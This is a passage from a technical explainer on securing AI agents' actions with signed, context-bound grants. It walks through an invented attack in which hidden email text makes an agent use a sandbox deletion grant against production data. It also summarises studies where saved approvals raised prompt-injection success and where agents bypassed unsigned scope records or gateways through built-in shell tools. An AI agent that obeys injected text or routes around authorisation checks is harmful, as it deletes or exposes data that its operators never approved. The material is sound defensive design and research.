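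The researchers also examined how Codex saves approvals. It records the opening words of an approved command in a file that applies to all the user's projects. Because the record omits the project and the reason for the approval, a matching command in another project can run without a new prompt. The researchers informed the vendor. They confirmed the steps separately, using temporary files, but did not demonstrate a continuous attack through the Codex interface.

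#### How much each approval covers

The eight coding agents that Zhang and colleagues studied differ widely in how much a saved approval covers. Four of them can turn a user's consent into a rule that permits later actions:

| Agent | What a later action must match | Share of previously restricted actions allowed after 64 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---:|
| Goose | The tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The program at the start of the command | 84% |
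| Codex | The opening words of the command | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command, in the same project | 11% |

To get the percentages, the researchers collected the approvals that a series of harmless tasks would produce, then checked how many actions that normally need permission in other tasks those approvals would allow. Goose reached 100% after one task, because approving one shell command permits every later use of the shell tool. Gemini CLI saves only the program's name, so permission to change one file's access settings also covers other files.

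OpenCode's rules, as written, are narrower than Codex's, but the two produced almost the same result, partly because the measure depends on how often later tasks repeat earlier commands. The measure doesn't capture the effect of moving an approval between projects, where OpenCode's restriction should make the most difference.

#### Measuring the effect of saved permissions

An agent with many saved approvals might do more harm because the model attempts more harmful actions, or because fewer of them need permission. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations in 508 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They added a layer of software that imitated the way real agents save approvals, and varied how many ordinary tasks came before each attack. The success rate is the product of three quantities:

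success rate = share of cases with a harmful attempt × share of attempts that run without a prompt × share of those that achieve the harm

For GPT-4.1 after one earlier task, this gives 0.393 × 0.173 × 0.780, or about 5%. After 64 tasks, it gives 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687, or about 28%. The model attempted harmful actions at nearly the same rate in both cases, but after 64 tasks almost all of its attempts matched an earlier approval. With no earlier approvals, the success rate was zero because the software blocked every harmful action that the current task did not permit.

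The largest increase was 35.1 percentage points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one harmful attempt for each number of earlier tasks tested, and none succeeded. When the model resisted the attack, there were few harmful attempts for saved permissions to allow, although the authorisation layer treated its attempts like any other model's.

Narrower approvals reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. The following success rates are for the four models with clear increases, after 64 earlier tasks:

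| Model | Approval covers the whole tool | Approval covers a group, such as one email domain | Approval covers one exact resource | No reuse across tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0% |

If a user approves an email to one address, a later malicious task may send something else to the same address, because the approval records the recipient but not the original task.

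The test's design guaranteed the zeros in the last column, because none of the harmful actions belonged to the current task and the rule allowed only that task's actions. The rule also makes users approve legitimate actions again in every new task, which the success rates don't measure.

#### Tests on three real agents

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the problem also arose in real products by running Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 cases from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In each case they kept the key feature of the approved action but changed something around it, so that the action also had an unwanted effect. The effect was harmless, usually creating a marker file inside an isolated container. They chose the cases before running any agent, so they could not pick those with the strongest results.

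The cases covered five kinds of change:

| What changed around the action | Cases |
|---|---:|
| The program that runs | 21 |
| The contents of a script | 2 |
| A software library that the script uses | 20 |
| The configuration | 10 |
| The project or working folder | 2 |

Each agent ran every case five times with no saved approvals and five times with approvals saved from earlier harmless work. The saved approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points across the three agents.

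In one Goose case, a user approved the shell tool so that the agent could run a benchmark script, and Goose saved a rule that always allowed the shell. Someone then changed the script to also write a marker file. Goose ran the changed script without asking, and the marker appeared in all five repetitions. Without the saved rule, Goose asked for permission again, the test software refused, and no marker appeared.

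The increase shows how much saved approvals matter when someone would have refused the new request, as in this example. Real users sometimes approve a second request without reading it carefully, and in those cases a fresh prompt would not have prevented the harm. The increase doesn't predict how many attacks would succeed against an ordinary developer.

Agents with broader approvals were generally more vulnerable. Saved approvals increased the success rate for four kinds of change in Goose and three in Gemini CLI, while the increases in Codex were limited. Goose and Codex both used GPT-5.6 Luna, so the model can't explain the gap between them, but they differ in other ways, including how they construct commands. Gemini CLI used a Gemini model, which makes its results harder to compare.

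Changing the contents of a script produced the largest increases, of 30 percentage points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose, but these figures come from only two cases. The results for changed programs (21 cases) and libraries (20 cases) are more reliable, with increases of up to 46 points.

Of the five changes, switching the project or working folder is the closest to moving from a sandbox to production. It produced no increase in any of the agents, but this result rests on only two cases. The live tests left out OpenCode, the only agent in the comparison that ties reusable approvals to a project, so they provide little evidence about whether such a restriction works in practice.

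The coding agents' approvals were also local permission files, not signed tokens, and nobody moved them between executors. In the hotel experiment the production token was signed, but the researchers did not present a valid token from one environment in another. Neither study tested a signed sandbox grant in a production queue. Such a trial could measure how often agents or job queues send a grant to the wrong environment, and how many executors in use would accept it.

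## What must a signed grant say, and who fills it in?

Acme's production executor accepted a sandbox grant because no claim in the grant identified the sandbox. Context binding means putting tenant and workspace identifiers in the signed claims and requiring them to match the tenant and workspace where the action runs. It works only if the issuer fills in the identifiers correctly, because the executor can only compare them with its own.

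### A complete grant for the Acme deletion

Here is the sandbox grant from the invented attack, with the missing claims added:

```
{
  "iss": "crm-issuer",
  "aud": "crm-executor",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Qm4x...7w" },
  "tenant": "tn_4b82e1",
  "workspace": "ws_91c0d7",
  "action": "crm.delete_inactive",
  "args_sha256": "5c1e...a9",
  "policy_version": "v12",
  "iat": 1791194400,
  "exp": 1791195000,
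  "jti": "g-7f31"
}
```

The identifiers `tn_4b82e1` and `ws_91c0d7` identify Acme and its sandbox. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and correspond to 10:00 and 10:10 UTC on 5 October 2026. The JWT standard doesn't define names such as `tenant` and `workspace`, so the developers of the issuer and the executor have to agree on them.

| Claim | What it records | Misuse that the executor can refuse |
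|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer that made the decision | A grant from an issuer with no authority over this workspace |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the service that should accept the grant | Presenting the grant to a different service, such as billing |
| `cnf` | A fingerprint of the holder's public key | Use by someone who copied the grant from a log |
| `tenant` | The customer whose policy the issuer applied | Using Borealis's approval on Acme's data |
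| `workspace` | The division whose policy the issuer applied | Using a sandbox approval in production |
| `action` | The approved tool | Using permission to delete contacts to export them |
| `args_sha256` | A digest of the approved arguments | Moving the cut-off date after approval |
| `policy_version` | The rules in force at the time | Using an approval after Acme has tightened the rules |
| `iat` | The time of issue | Using a grant that predates a known break-in |
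| `exp` | The time of expiry | Using a forgotten grant the next day |
| `jti` | A unique identifier for this grant | Carrying out one approval twice |

As with Microsoft's Actor tokens, none of this has any effect unless the software receiving the grant makes the comparison.

To use `iss`, the executor needs a record of what each issuer may sign for. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) proposes a registry that holds each issuer's public key, role and signing algorithm. The executor takes the algorithm from the registry and ignores the one in the token's header, so an attacker can't choose a weaker algorithm. An operator could add to the registry the tenants and workspaces each issuer may sign for.

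The `action` claim is only as informative as the tool it names. Chen tested a tool called `send_raw_sql`, which passes any command to a database. Chen's system reserves part of a risk budget for each action and blocks actions that would exceed the budget, which was 500 units in this test. When the system classified calls by tool name, it treated a command to delete an entire table as an ordinary external request. That needed only 230 units, so the deletion ran. A recognised deletion would have needed 1,000. A stricter version classified the command inside the call and blocked it. An issuer has to examine the command in the same way before signing a grant.

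If Acme stops allowing automatic deletions at 10:05, an executor that knows the current rules can use the policy version in a grant signed at 10:00 to refuse it. Coetzee's tokens have no policy version claim. The design instead puts a hash of the policy in a signed receipt for each decision, which would help an auditor later but not an executor that has only the token.

Coetzee recommends that a token for a single transaction last only seconds. Acme's ten minutes allow for time in the queue but give an attacker longer to misuse the grant. The service could shorten the period by keeping the approval on record and signing the grant only when a worker is ready. Including the issue time as well as the expiry lets the executor calculate the grant's lifetime and refuse a grant that lasts far too long, perhaps because of a fault in the issuer.

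### Turning the arguments into one digest

A hash function gives a completely different result if even one byte of its input changes. This causes trouble with JSON, because software can write the same data in many ways. Suppose the deletion tool also takes a `limit`, the largest number of contacts it may delete. Two programs might write the same arguments like this:

```
{"inactive_since": "2024-01-01", "limit": 500}
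{ "limit":500, "inactive_since":"2024-01-01" }
```

Hashing these lines directly would give two digests, and the executor would refuse a legitimate job. Canonicalisation rewrites data in one standard form before hashing. If both programs sort the field names and remove unnecessary spaces, they get the same text:

```
{"inactive_since":"2024-01-01","limit":500}
```

The bytes are now identical, so the hash is too.

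Coetzee's draft gives an exact procedure, based on an existing standard for canonical JSON. It hashes an object with three fields: the tool, its parameters, and the target (the resource or service the action affects).

digest = SHA-256("spt-txn-intent-v1" ‖ zero byte ‖ canonical JSON)

Here ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The fixed label at the front prevents a digest made for this purpose from matching one made for another. The draft uses different labels for receipts and for evidence of identity.

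Even an instruction to sort the names is ambiguous. Coetzee sorts them by the 16-bit units that some programming languages use to store text. Chen, who hashes the state of a database, sorts column names by Unicode character number. The two orders are the same for ordinary English names, but an emoji comes before the single-character ligature "ﬁ" in Coetzee's order and after it in Chen's. An issuer and an executor that followed different rules would therefore disagree about some calls.

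A disagreement of this kind usually blocks valid work, which is a nuisance but not a breach. The dangerous case is a digest that matches although the issuer and the executor have understood the arguments differently. An attacker might submit the same field twice:

```
{"inactive_since":"2024-01-01","inactive_since":"2026-01-01"}
```

When a name appears twice in a JSON object, some software keeps the first value and some keeps the last. The issuer could approve a deletion with a 2024 cut-off while the executor, given the same text, used 2026. Coetzee requires software to reject duplicate names.

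Large numbers cause a similar problem. Many programs store JSON numbers in a format that can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³, so they read 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. If those were contact IDs, permission to delete one contact would produce the same digest as permission to delete the other. Coetzee rejects whole numbers beyond this range, along with all fractions, and requires amounts of money to be written as text. Chen rounds decimal values to six places, so two database states that differ only beyond the sixth place can have the same hash. That may be acceptable for detecting changes in a database but is riskier for the arguments of a payment.

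Coetzee ranks a mismatch between the issuer's and executor's canonicalisation as the most likely of eight classes of risk, and calls it "a full authorization bypass". The ranking is a judgement, not based on incident figures. To prevent a mismatch, the draft has both components use the same canonicalisation code. Because they would then share any bug in that code, the draft also requires developers to test the code with large numbers of malformed inputs and compare its output with an independent program's.

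A correct digest can cover calls with different effects if a tool's defaults differ between environments. Suppose an agent leaves `limit` out of a call that deletes contacts, and the default is 100 in the sandbox but unlimited in production. The call can then delete more contacts in production, even though its arguments and digest are the same. The issuer can prevent this by filling in every default before hashing the arguments, provided the executor uses those values.

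Hashing also does little to keep arguments secret. Someone who obtains the grant and knows the tool can hash every plausible cut-off date until one matches.

### Identifiers that cannot be confused

An issuer might try to save space by combining the tenant and workspace in a single hash. If it simply joins the two identifiers, different pairs can produce the same text:

| Tenant | Workspace | Joined text | Start of the SHA-256 hash |
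|---|---|---|---|
| `ab` | `c` | `abc` | `ba7816bf` |
| `a` | `bc` | `abc` | `ba7816bf` |

If two tenant and workspace pairs produce the same string when their identifiers are joined, a grant for either pair would be valid for the other. An attacker who can choose a tenant name when opening an account could create such a match deliberately. Adding a hyphen between the identifiers helps only if they can't contain hyphens. Otherwise, tenant `acme` with workspace `test-prod` and tenant `acme-test` with workspace `prod` both become `acme-test-prod`.

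A structured encoding removes the ambiguity because it marks where each value begins and ends:

```
{"tenant":"ab","workspace":"c"}
{"tenant":"a","workspace":"bc"}
```

These texts differ, so their hashes do too. An attacker cannot fake the boundary by putting a quotation mark in a name, because JSON puts a backslash before a quotation mark inside a value. The example grant goes further by keeping the two identifiers as separate claims, which also makes them readable in a log.

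The identifiers need to be globally unique as well. Acme and Borealis may both have a workspace called `prod`. If the grant contains only that name, or if the executor checks the workspace but not the tenant, Borealis's approval will match Acme's production system. If the service instead assigns each workspace an identifier that it never gives to another, such as `ws_91c0d7`, the two workspaces remain distinguishable even when a developer omits the tenant check.

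Acme might also close its account, and another company could then register the name `acme`. A ten-minute grant will probably have expired by then, but policies, saved approvals and audit records may remain. A permanent identifier continues to refer to the original tenant even if its name is changed or reused.

Even a well-chosen identifier can fail to distinguish two workspaces if one is a copy of the other. If Acme creates its sandbox by copying production, and the workspace identifier is stored in the database, the sandbox will start with production's identifier. The executor should therefore get its identifier from the system that creates workspaces, which should assign a new one to each copy.

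### Where the tenant and workspace come from

Precise claims give no protection if an attacker can choose their values. Suppose Acme's sandbox issuer always applies the sandbox policy but copies the `workspace` claim from the agent's request. The hidden text in the email then only has to also tell the agent to request production's identifier. The issuer approves the deletion under the sandbox rules and signs a grant for production. Because the grant is correctly signed and contains production's identifier, the production executor accepts it and deletes the 6,100 contacts.

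The issuer could prevent this attack by using the same value to select the policy and fill in the claim. A request for production would then fall under the production policy and wait for a person's approval. But the agent would still be choosing where to act, and the hotel experiment showed how readily some models will name a second tenant when they have a plausible reason. The value must therefore come from a source the model can't write to, such as a verified credential or the application's own state. It can't come from tool arguments, or from the text of a job, where an agent may have written `environment: production`.

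Coetzee's draft recommends that issuers rely on attested identity, a signed statement from the computing platform about which program is making the request. Cloud providers and Kubernetes, a common system for running server software, can supply these statements. The issuer checks the signature and requires an expiry time. For most kinds of statement, it also requires an audience, so nobody can reuse a statement made for another service. It then puts a hash of the statement in the token so an auditor can later check what evidence the issuer relied on.

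Coetzee has the issuer grant only the permissions that the program requests and policy allows, since otherwise any program with a valid identity could obtain any permission. The program's identity may not be enough to determine the workspace. Acme uses the same agent for the sandbox and production, so the issuer must also know which workspace the user is working in. If Acme ran a separate copy of the agent for each, the issuer could look up the workspace from the program's identity.

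#### Four levels in a working application

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, describe an application for managing customer records that gets the workspace from its own state. A model proposes actions, and the application carries them out through the same code that serves its human users. It enforces the tenant and workspace at four levels:

1. The application reads the current workspace from the address of the page the user has open, so the model does not infer it.
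2. The code that sends requests to the server adds the workspace identifier to each one.
3. The server checks that the signed-in user may use that workspace and determines the tenant.
4. The database layer restricts every read and write to that tenant and workspace.

The later levels don't fully compensate for a mistake at the first. An Acme employee may use both the sandbox and production, so the server would accept either identifier, and the database layer would consistently apply the wrong one if it received that one. Using the page address gives someone with the sandbox open in one browser tab and production in another the right workspace in each, whereas a single stored "current workspace" for that person would be wrong in one of them. This advantage would disappear if the agent could open pages in the application, because it could then choose the address.

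Early versions of the application calculated the user's permitted actions only at the start of a session, so they missed later changes of workspace. The deployed version recalculates the permitted actions after each switch. It also ties a pending confirmation to one conversation, so clicking "confirm" in one chat can't release actions waiting in another.

Sohail and Haider ran 25 scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, an older and deliberately modest model, once with every safeguard on and once with permission filtering, validation and human confirmation off. Three scenarios involved a second workspace. In one, a user asked to update "the client I was working on yesterday", whose record was in another workspace. No change crossed between workspaces in either condition.

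However, the workspace checks stayed on throughout, so the experiment did not measure what would happen without them. Sohail and Haider argue that repeating the trials would not change the result, because code enforces the boundary whatever the model proposes. That is true of any query that passes through the check, but three scenarios can't establish that every query does. The hotel database, where a guest lookup could cross between tenants, shows why that is worth testing separately.

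With the three safeguards off, the system also changed the wrong records twice within the correct workspace. In one test, a user asked it to update John's phone number when there were three clients named John. The model picked the wrong one and reported success. The user had permission, the workspace was correct and the arguments were valid. A grant for that call would have passed every comparison in the claims table, because it would have described exactly what the issuer approved. With the safeguards on, the application listed the three clients and asked the user to choose.

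This application handles requests while the user's page is open. Acme's worker may take a job from the queue after the user has closed the page, when there is no address left to read, so the issuer must record the workspace in the grant while the address is still available.

### What four published formats bind

Only one of four formats published in 2026 has a place for the tenant, and none has a field for the workspace. One of the four, the action envelope in Wang's *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), is a portable record of what an agent proposed, who approved it and what happened.

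| | AgentCap token (Suresh and Gao) | Authority Frontier token (Chen) | Action envelope (Wang) | SPT-Txn transaction token (Coetzee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Action, resource and stated purpose | Hash of the action in standard form | Action identity and goal | Tool and target, through an optional digest |
| Arguments | No digest listed | Covered by the action hash | No digest listed | Covered by the same digest |
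| Tenant | None | None by name | Yes | None by name |
| Workspace | None | None by name | None | None by name |
| Holder | Agent identifier | None listed | Agent identifier | Public key |
| Audience | None | None listed | None listed | Yes |
| Policy version | None | Yes | None listed | Only in the receipt |
| Expiry | Yes | Yes | None listed | Yes |
| Standing at the IETF | None: research paper | None: research paper | None: research paper | Individual Internet-Draft |

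AgentCap ties each token to a session. This separates the sandbox from production only if each session belongs to one workspace, and Acme's agent can work in both during the same session. The token also contains no argument digest, so AgentCap depends on its trusted wrapper, the software between the agent and its tools, to send the arguments the issuer approved.

Chen's token has two fields that might stop Acme's attack indirectly. One is a hash of the data that the decision relied on. If the issuer had counted the 31 inactive contacts in the sandbox, the production executor would find 6,100 and reject the token because the hashes differ. The hashes would match, however, if the sandbox were an exact copy of production or if the issuer had read no contacts before deciding. The other field, `boundary_key`, identifies the budget that an action draws on. In Chen's refund test, the boundary includes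 the merchant and the customer, so it comes close to identifying a tenant. In the database experiments, it covers a model, a scenario and a single run. The field therefore separates tenants only if the operator defines it that way.

Wang's envelope records the tenant and can also describe an action's destination, including the receiving tenant and whether the agent used a company or personal account. Wang tested the value of the destination information on 96 cases, made by running 24 templates through four kinds of agent software. When the system ignored this information, it handled 87.5% of cases correctly, down from 100%, and sent 17% for human review, down from 29%. Wang has not published the cases, which test whether the system chooses the right form of review, not whether someone can move an approval between tenants.

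The envelope also serves a different purpose from a grant. Wang doesn't require a signature on it, and some of the software it covers reports an action only after carrying it out. In that case, the envelope can show an investigator which tenant the action affected, but it can't authorise or prevent the action.

Coetzee's format protects arguments more strongly than the other three and is the only one submitted to the IETF. However, it is an individual submission that no working group has adopted, and its intended status is Experimental. The July 2026 version expires on 20 January 2027. It corrects two substantive errors in the previous version, one of which was citing OAuth's general security guidance as if it were the specification for transaction tokens.

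A deployment could add Acme's context to this format by putting the workspace in the `target` field, which the digest covers, or by adding tenant and workspace to the permitted scope, where text values must match exactly. Coetzee doesn't prescribe names for the tenant or workspace fields, so two products could follow the draft and still fail to recognise each other's tenant field. Separate `tenant` and `workspace` claims would also work, but only if executors are written to check them.

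## What must the executor check before it acts?

Before running the Acme job, a worker must use the job, the signed grant and its own settings to verify that the issuer approved this call for the tenant and workspace where the call will run.

### The verification algorithm

In the pseudocode below, `ctx` holds the service name, tenant and workspace that the executor expects. `require` refuses the job and logs the reason if a condition is false or the executor can't evaluate it.

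```
execute(job, grant, holder_proof, ctx):

  # 1. Permitted algorithm and key, then the signature
  token  = parse_strictly(grant)         # missing or malformed claim: refuse
  signer = issuer_registry[token.iss]    # unknown issuer: refuse
  require token.header.alg == signer.algorithm
  require signature_valid(grant, signer.public_key, signer.algorithm)

  # 2. Issuer, audience and holder
  require signer.may_approve_for(ctx.tenant, ctx.workspace)
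  require token.aud == ctx.service
  require proof_valid(holder_proof, token.cnf)

  # 3. Times
  require token.iat <= now + 5 seconds
  require now < token.exp
  require token.exp - token.iat <= 10 minutes

  # 4. Tenant and workspace
  require token.tenant    == ctx.tenant
  require token.workspace == ctx.workspace

  # 5. The call itself
  call = canonical_form(job.action, job.arguments)
  require token.action == call.action
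  require token.args_sha256 == digest(call)

  # 6. Policy and revocation
  require token.policy_version == current_policy_version(ctx)
  require not revoked(token)

  # 7. Use the grant up, then act
  require consume_once(token.iss, token.jti)
  credential = credential_for(token.tenant, token.workspace)
  return run(call, credential)
```

In step 1 the executor reads the issuer's name before it checks the signature. This is safe because the executor uses the name only to find a key in its own registry. If an attacker writes a false name, the executor fetches a key that doesn't match the signature.

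The registry should hold public keys. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that checks users' messages with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and verify a signature. That suits a single well-protected gateway, but if every worker held such a key, anyone who took over one worker could sign grants for all of them.

Step 5 recomputes the digest from the job because a digest that arrived with the job would prove nothing about the arguments. The last line then runs `call`, the same object the executor hashed, rather than going back to the job's original text, which a second parser might read differently.

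`consume_once` must check that a grant is unused and mark it as used in a single atomic (indivisible) operation. Otherwise two workers could both find the grant unused and both run the deletion. Kodathala's gateway uses a shared store with a command that writes an identifier only if it is absent. Fatmi tested a similar operation by sending a million copies of one request through 64 concurrent workers, and the action never ran twice.

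The executor marks the grant as used only after all the other checks pass. If it did this first, an attacker could present a sandbox grant in production, have it refused, and still prevent the legitimate sandbox job from running.

A short gap remains between the revocation check and the action. Fatmi points out that closing it completely would require locking the whole system's state during every action. An executor can keep the gap to milliseconds by checking just before it acts. An executor that can't reach the revocation service should refuse the job.

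### The Acme attack again

The attack proceeds as before until a production worker takes the job at 10:02. This worker runs the algorithm above, and its workspace is set to `ws_2e60fa` in its settings.

| Check | In the grant or job | What the worker expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, key and signature | Signed by `crm-issuer` | The registered key for `crm-issuer` | Pass |
| Issuer | `crm-issuer` | An issuer that may approve for Acme's production workspace | Pass |
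| Audience | `crm-executor` | `crm-executor` | Pass |
| Holder | Proof from Acme's agent | The key named in the grant | Pass |
| Times | 10:00 to 10:10 | A period that includes 10:02 | Pass |
| Tenant | `tn_4b82e1` | `tn_4b82e1` | Pass |
| Workspace | `ws_91c0d7` | `ws_2e60fa` | **Refuse** |

The workspace comparison stops the attack, so the 6,100 real contacts aren't deleted. The worker never checks the argument digest, which would have matched. It hasn't consumed the grant, so a sandbox worker can still use it before 10:10 to delete the 31 synthetic contacts, as the issuer intended.

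If the attacker changes the workspace claim to `ws_2e60fa`, the signature check fails. If the attacker instead uses the hidden text to make the agent request a production grant, the issuer applies the production policy and asks a person to approve the grant.

### Where the expected values come from

The comparisons in step 4 are only as good as `ctx`. Suppose a developer writes this line instead:

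```
require token.workspace == job.workspace
```

The agent wrote the job, so hidden text can cause it to put the sandbox's identifier in the job. Both sides of the comparison then contain `ws_91c0d7`, so the check passes and the production worker deletes the real contacts, even though the match shows only that the agent copied a value correctly.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If a field affects what an action does, but approval and execution don't both bind it, whoever controls the data in between can change its value without changing any field the executor checks. For Acme, that field is the workspace. In the paper's prototype, the component that carries out the action also receives the caller's identity as a separate input and compares it with the permit, since an identity read from the permit would always match.

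For a worker that serves one workspace, the deployment system can write the tenant and workspace into the worker's settings when it creates the worker. Neither the agent nor anyone who submits jobs should be able to change those settings.

The workspace identifier that a worker checks grants against must match the database it opens. An engineer who copies the sandbox's settings into production might replace the database password but forget the workspace identifier. The worker would then accept sandbox grants and apply them to live data. Keeping both values in one record, which the worker looks up using its platform identity, is safer because nobody can update the password without the identifier.

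### Executors that serve many tenants

A worker that takes jobs for hundreds of customers can't have a single tenant fixed in its settings. It needs a new `ctx` for each job, from a source the agent can't write to.

One such source is a trusted router that accepts jobs over an authenticated connection, determines the tenant and workspace from that connection, and places each job in a queue reserved for that pair. The worker then identifies the tenant and workspace by the queue the job came from. This protection fails if agents can write to the queues directly.

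The platform can instead attach to each job a short-lived signed credential that names the job's tenant and workspace. The worker verifies this credential and fills in `ctx` from it before looking at the grant. The signature is essential because some agents in the hotel experiment bypassed an unsigned record of their scope. According to Baig and colleagues, the hotel company's production service also discards every identity header a client sends, so a false header can't reach code that might rely on it.

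#### Opening the right database

After the checks pass, the worker still has to open the right database. Many shared workers use one account that can reach every customer's data, or keep a connection open from the previous job. A small bug can then make an approved deletion delete the wrong customer's data, much as the background job in Scalekit's scenario used the first Salesforce token it found.

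In step 7, the worker therefore requests a credential for the tenant and workspace in the verified claims. That credential should work nowhere else, so that a later mistake in the code produces an error. Baig and colleagues explain that a query that avoids a filter in the application can return every tenant's rows, but the attempt fails if the database account can read only filtered views. Kodathala's gateway similarly keeps secrets in a broker, which releases them only after the gateway has authorised a call.

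Choosing the credential this way would stop the Acme attack even without the comparisons in step 4, because a worker that received the smuggled grant would open the sandbox and delete the 31 synthetic contacts. But the comparisons also protect the results, which go back to whoever submitted the job. Suppose Borealis submits an export job with a leaked Acme grant, in a deployment that doesn't require proof of possession. If the worker relied only on the grant, it would export Acme's contacts and send them to Borealis. Comparing the grant with the job's context would make it refuse.

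### Delays and retries

If a worker doesn't reach Acme's job until 10:15, the grant has expired and the issuer must evaluate the request again. Fatmi requires this for delayed actions and also for retries, because the policy or the data may have changed since the first attempt.

A new decision doesn't show whether the action has already happened. A worker might consume the grant and crash before the deletion, or finish the deletion and crash before reporting it. The grant is used up in both cases, but issuing another is right only in the first, because in the second it would repeat the deletion.

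Zheng and Yang handle this with an idempotency key, an identifier for the intended action that stays the same across retries. If the agent retries with a new permit and the same key, the executor returns the recorded result and doesn't act again. This avoids double payments but creates another way to confuse one tenant with another. If Acme and Borealis both use the key `cleanup-1`, a shared executor might return Acme's result to Borealis and never run Borealis's job. The stored key should include the tenant and workspace, and the executor should compare the context before it looks anything up.

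Fatmi's design marks the hash of an action as used, whereas the algorithm above marks the identifier of the grant. Marking the hash blocks duplicate actions even when they arrive with different permits. It also blocks a second, legitimate refund of the same amount to the same customer, unless the policy explicitly allows repetition or the request contains something that distinguishes the two refunds.

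### Approvals that release a held call

Acme's production policy requires a person's approval. Suppose an employee asks the agent at 14:00 to clean up production, and the manager doesn't approve the request until 16:30. If the issuer signed a long-lasting grant at 14:00 and relied on the queue to delay the action, a usable grant would exist for two and a half hours before anyone had approved it. The issuer should hold the request and sign only after approval, so that the grant can still expire within minutes.

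*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for such approvals. Only an authorised approver may answer, through a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge. The answer must be bound to every part of the held request that matters to the policy. An approver can release the request but can't change it or overrule the data owner's denial. If nobody answers, the request expires and counts as denied.

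In Acme's case, the approval screen should show the manager the tenant and workspace, and ideally the number of contacts affected, because `crm.delete_inactive` with a date looks the same for 31 synthetic records as for 6,100 real ones.

Designers disagree about what should happen after the manager approves the request. Fatmi's system adds the approval to the facts used in the policy check and evaluates the whole request again. If Acme had banned bulk deletions at 15:00, the approval at 16:30 would have no effect. This is the safer choice, although managers may be puzzled to see an approved job fail.

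The prototype that Millstone and colleagues released stores part of the held request and records whether that request may resume, but it doesn't rerun the policy or send the call. Their evaluation of 3,621 trials leaves out approvals that have to survive a long wait, so their specified conditions for these approvals are well argued but untested. An executor running the algorithm above would catch some mistakes in such a system, because it compares the policy version and recomputes the digest after the approval.

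### When the guarantee holds

The algorithm supports a precise claim. If an action runs in workspace *w* of tenant *t*, then an issuer with authority over *w* approved that exact call for *t* and *w*. The claim depends on four conditions:

| Condition | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Nobody else can produce the issuer's signature | An attacker signs a production grant |
| No two tenants or workspaces share an identifier | Borealis's grant for `prod` matches Acme's `prod` |
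| `ctx` correctly describes where the action will run | A production worker labelled as the sandbox accepts sandbox grants |
| Every route to the tool passes through the check | An attacker acts without any grant |

If an action has run in *w*, the executor must have accepted a grant for it, because no route avoids the check. Nobody can forge the signature, so an authorised issuer wrote the grant's claims. Those claims matched `ctx`, which correctly described *w*, and no other workspace has the same identifier, so the issuer's approval was for *w*. The issuer must also fill in the claims from a source the agent can't influence. Otherwise, the grant would identify *w* correctly but be based on another workspace's policy.

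Zheng and Yang prove a broader result in the same way, for a chain of several components that each pass a request to the next. They also tested a prototype against 2,560 attacks, which covered 32 kinds of fault in four kinds of work, such as payments and software deployment, with 20 variations of each combination. The full system carried out no harmful action. A version with only a policy gateway and a final check allowed 65.6% of the attacks, and a version that relied on a permit bound to the exact action allowed 81.3%.

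In a control test with a direct path to the tool, the harmful action went through even though every check on the normal route still worked correctly. Even good checks can't stop an action that bypasses them.

The percentages depend on which 32 faults the researchers chose to include, and none of those faults consists of using an unaltered permit in another tenant or workspace. The researchers fed each attack directly into the software without a language model, and they state that the results don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. Both are founders of the security company ZAST.AI.

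Ways to bypass the check also occur in ordinary agent software. When Kodathala connected a gateway to two agent products but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model performed the sensitive action with those tools and never called the gateway. At Acme, an agent might bypass the executor through an old administration page, or with a database password from a file it can read. The service can close most of these routes by giving the production credentials and network access only to the executor.

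### What Faramesh's tests cover

Fatmi published measurements of Faramesh in January 2026. They come from a single process on one Apple M1 workstation, with an executor that accepts a job only if it arrives with a matching permit:

| Attempt | Number of attempts | Successes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Call the tool directly, without a permit | 10,000 | 0 |
| Reach the tool through a different software library | 10,000 | 0 |
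| Reuse an old permit for a new action | 10,000 | 0 |

None of the published attacks moves the same action to another tenant, so they don't test the tenant limit on Fatmi's permits. The attack in the third row comes closest, but it uses a new action, which has a new hash, so the executor can refuse it by comparing hashes alone. Acme's first executor, which had no workspace check, would have passed the same test.

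Another published figure is hard to reconcile with these zeros. Fatmi defines "coverage" as one minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid permit, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, this figure means that about seven in every 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberately malformed requests and faults introduced by the test software, which suggests the measure also counts attempts the executor refused.

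#### Does the executor have to check?

Fatmi's paper gives conflicting answers about whether the executor must validate permits. Its implementation notes call validation by the executor additional protection that is "not required for semantic correctness". But its interface description requires executors to reject any request without a valid permit for that action, and its rules on the life of a permit require validation when the action runs.

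The first statement can be true in a system where the executor has no standing access to the database and receives a narrow credential only after the issuer permits a particular action, because the credential itself then limits what the executor can do. The notes recommend this arrangement and also assume that executors obey the issuer's decisions.

Acme's production worker already has the password to the live database, so only its own check prevents a wrongly routed job from running. The three zeros in the table also depend on the executor refusing jobs. An operator should therefore follow the stricter rule and apply the implementation note only where another component enforces the same limit.

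### Checks in the prompt and checks outside it

A service could try to save work by putting the token rule in the model's prompt and relying on the model to apply it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (August 2026) compares defences in the prompt with verification outside the model. An October 2026 revision corrects several of the first version's headline results, so the revised figures are the ones to use.

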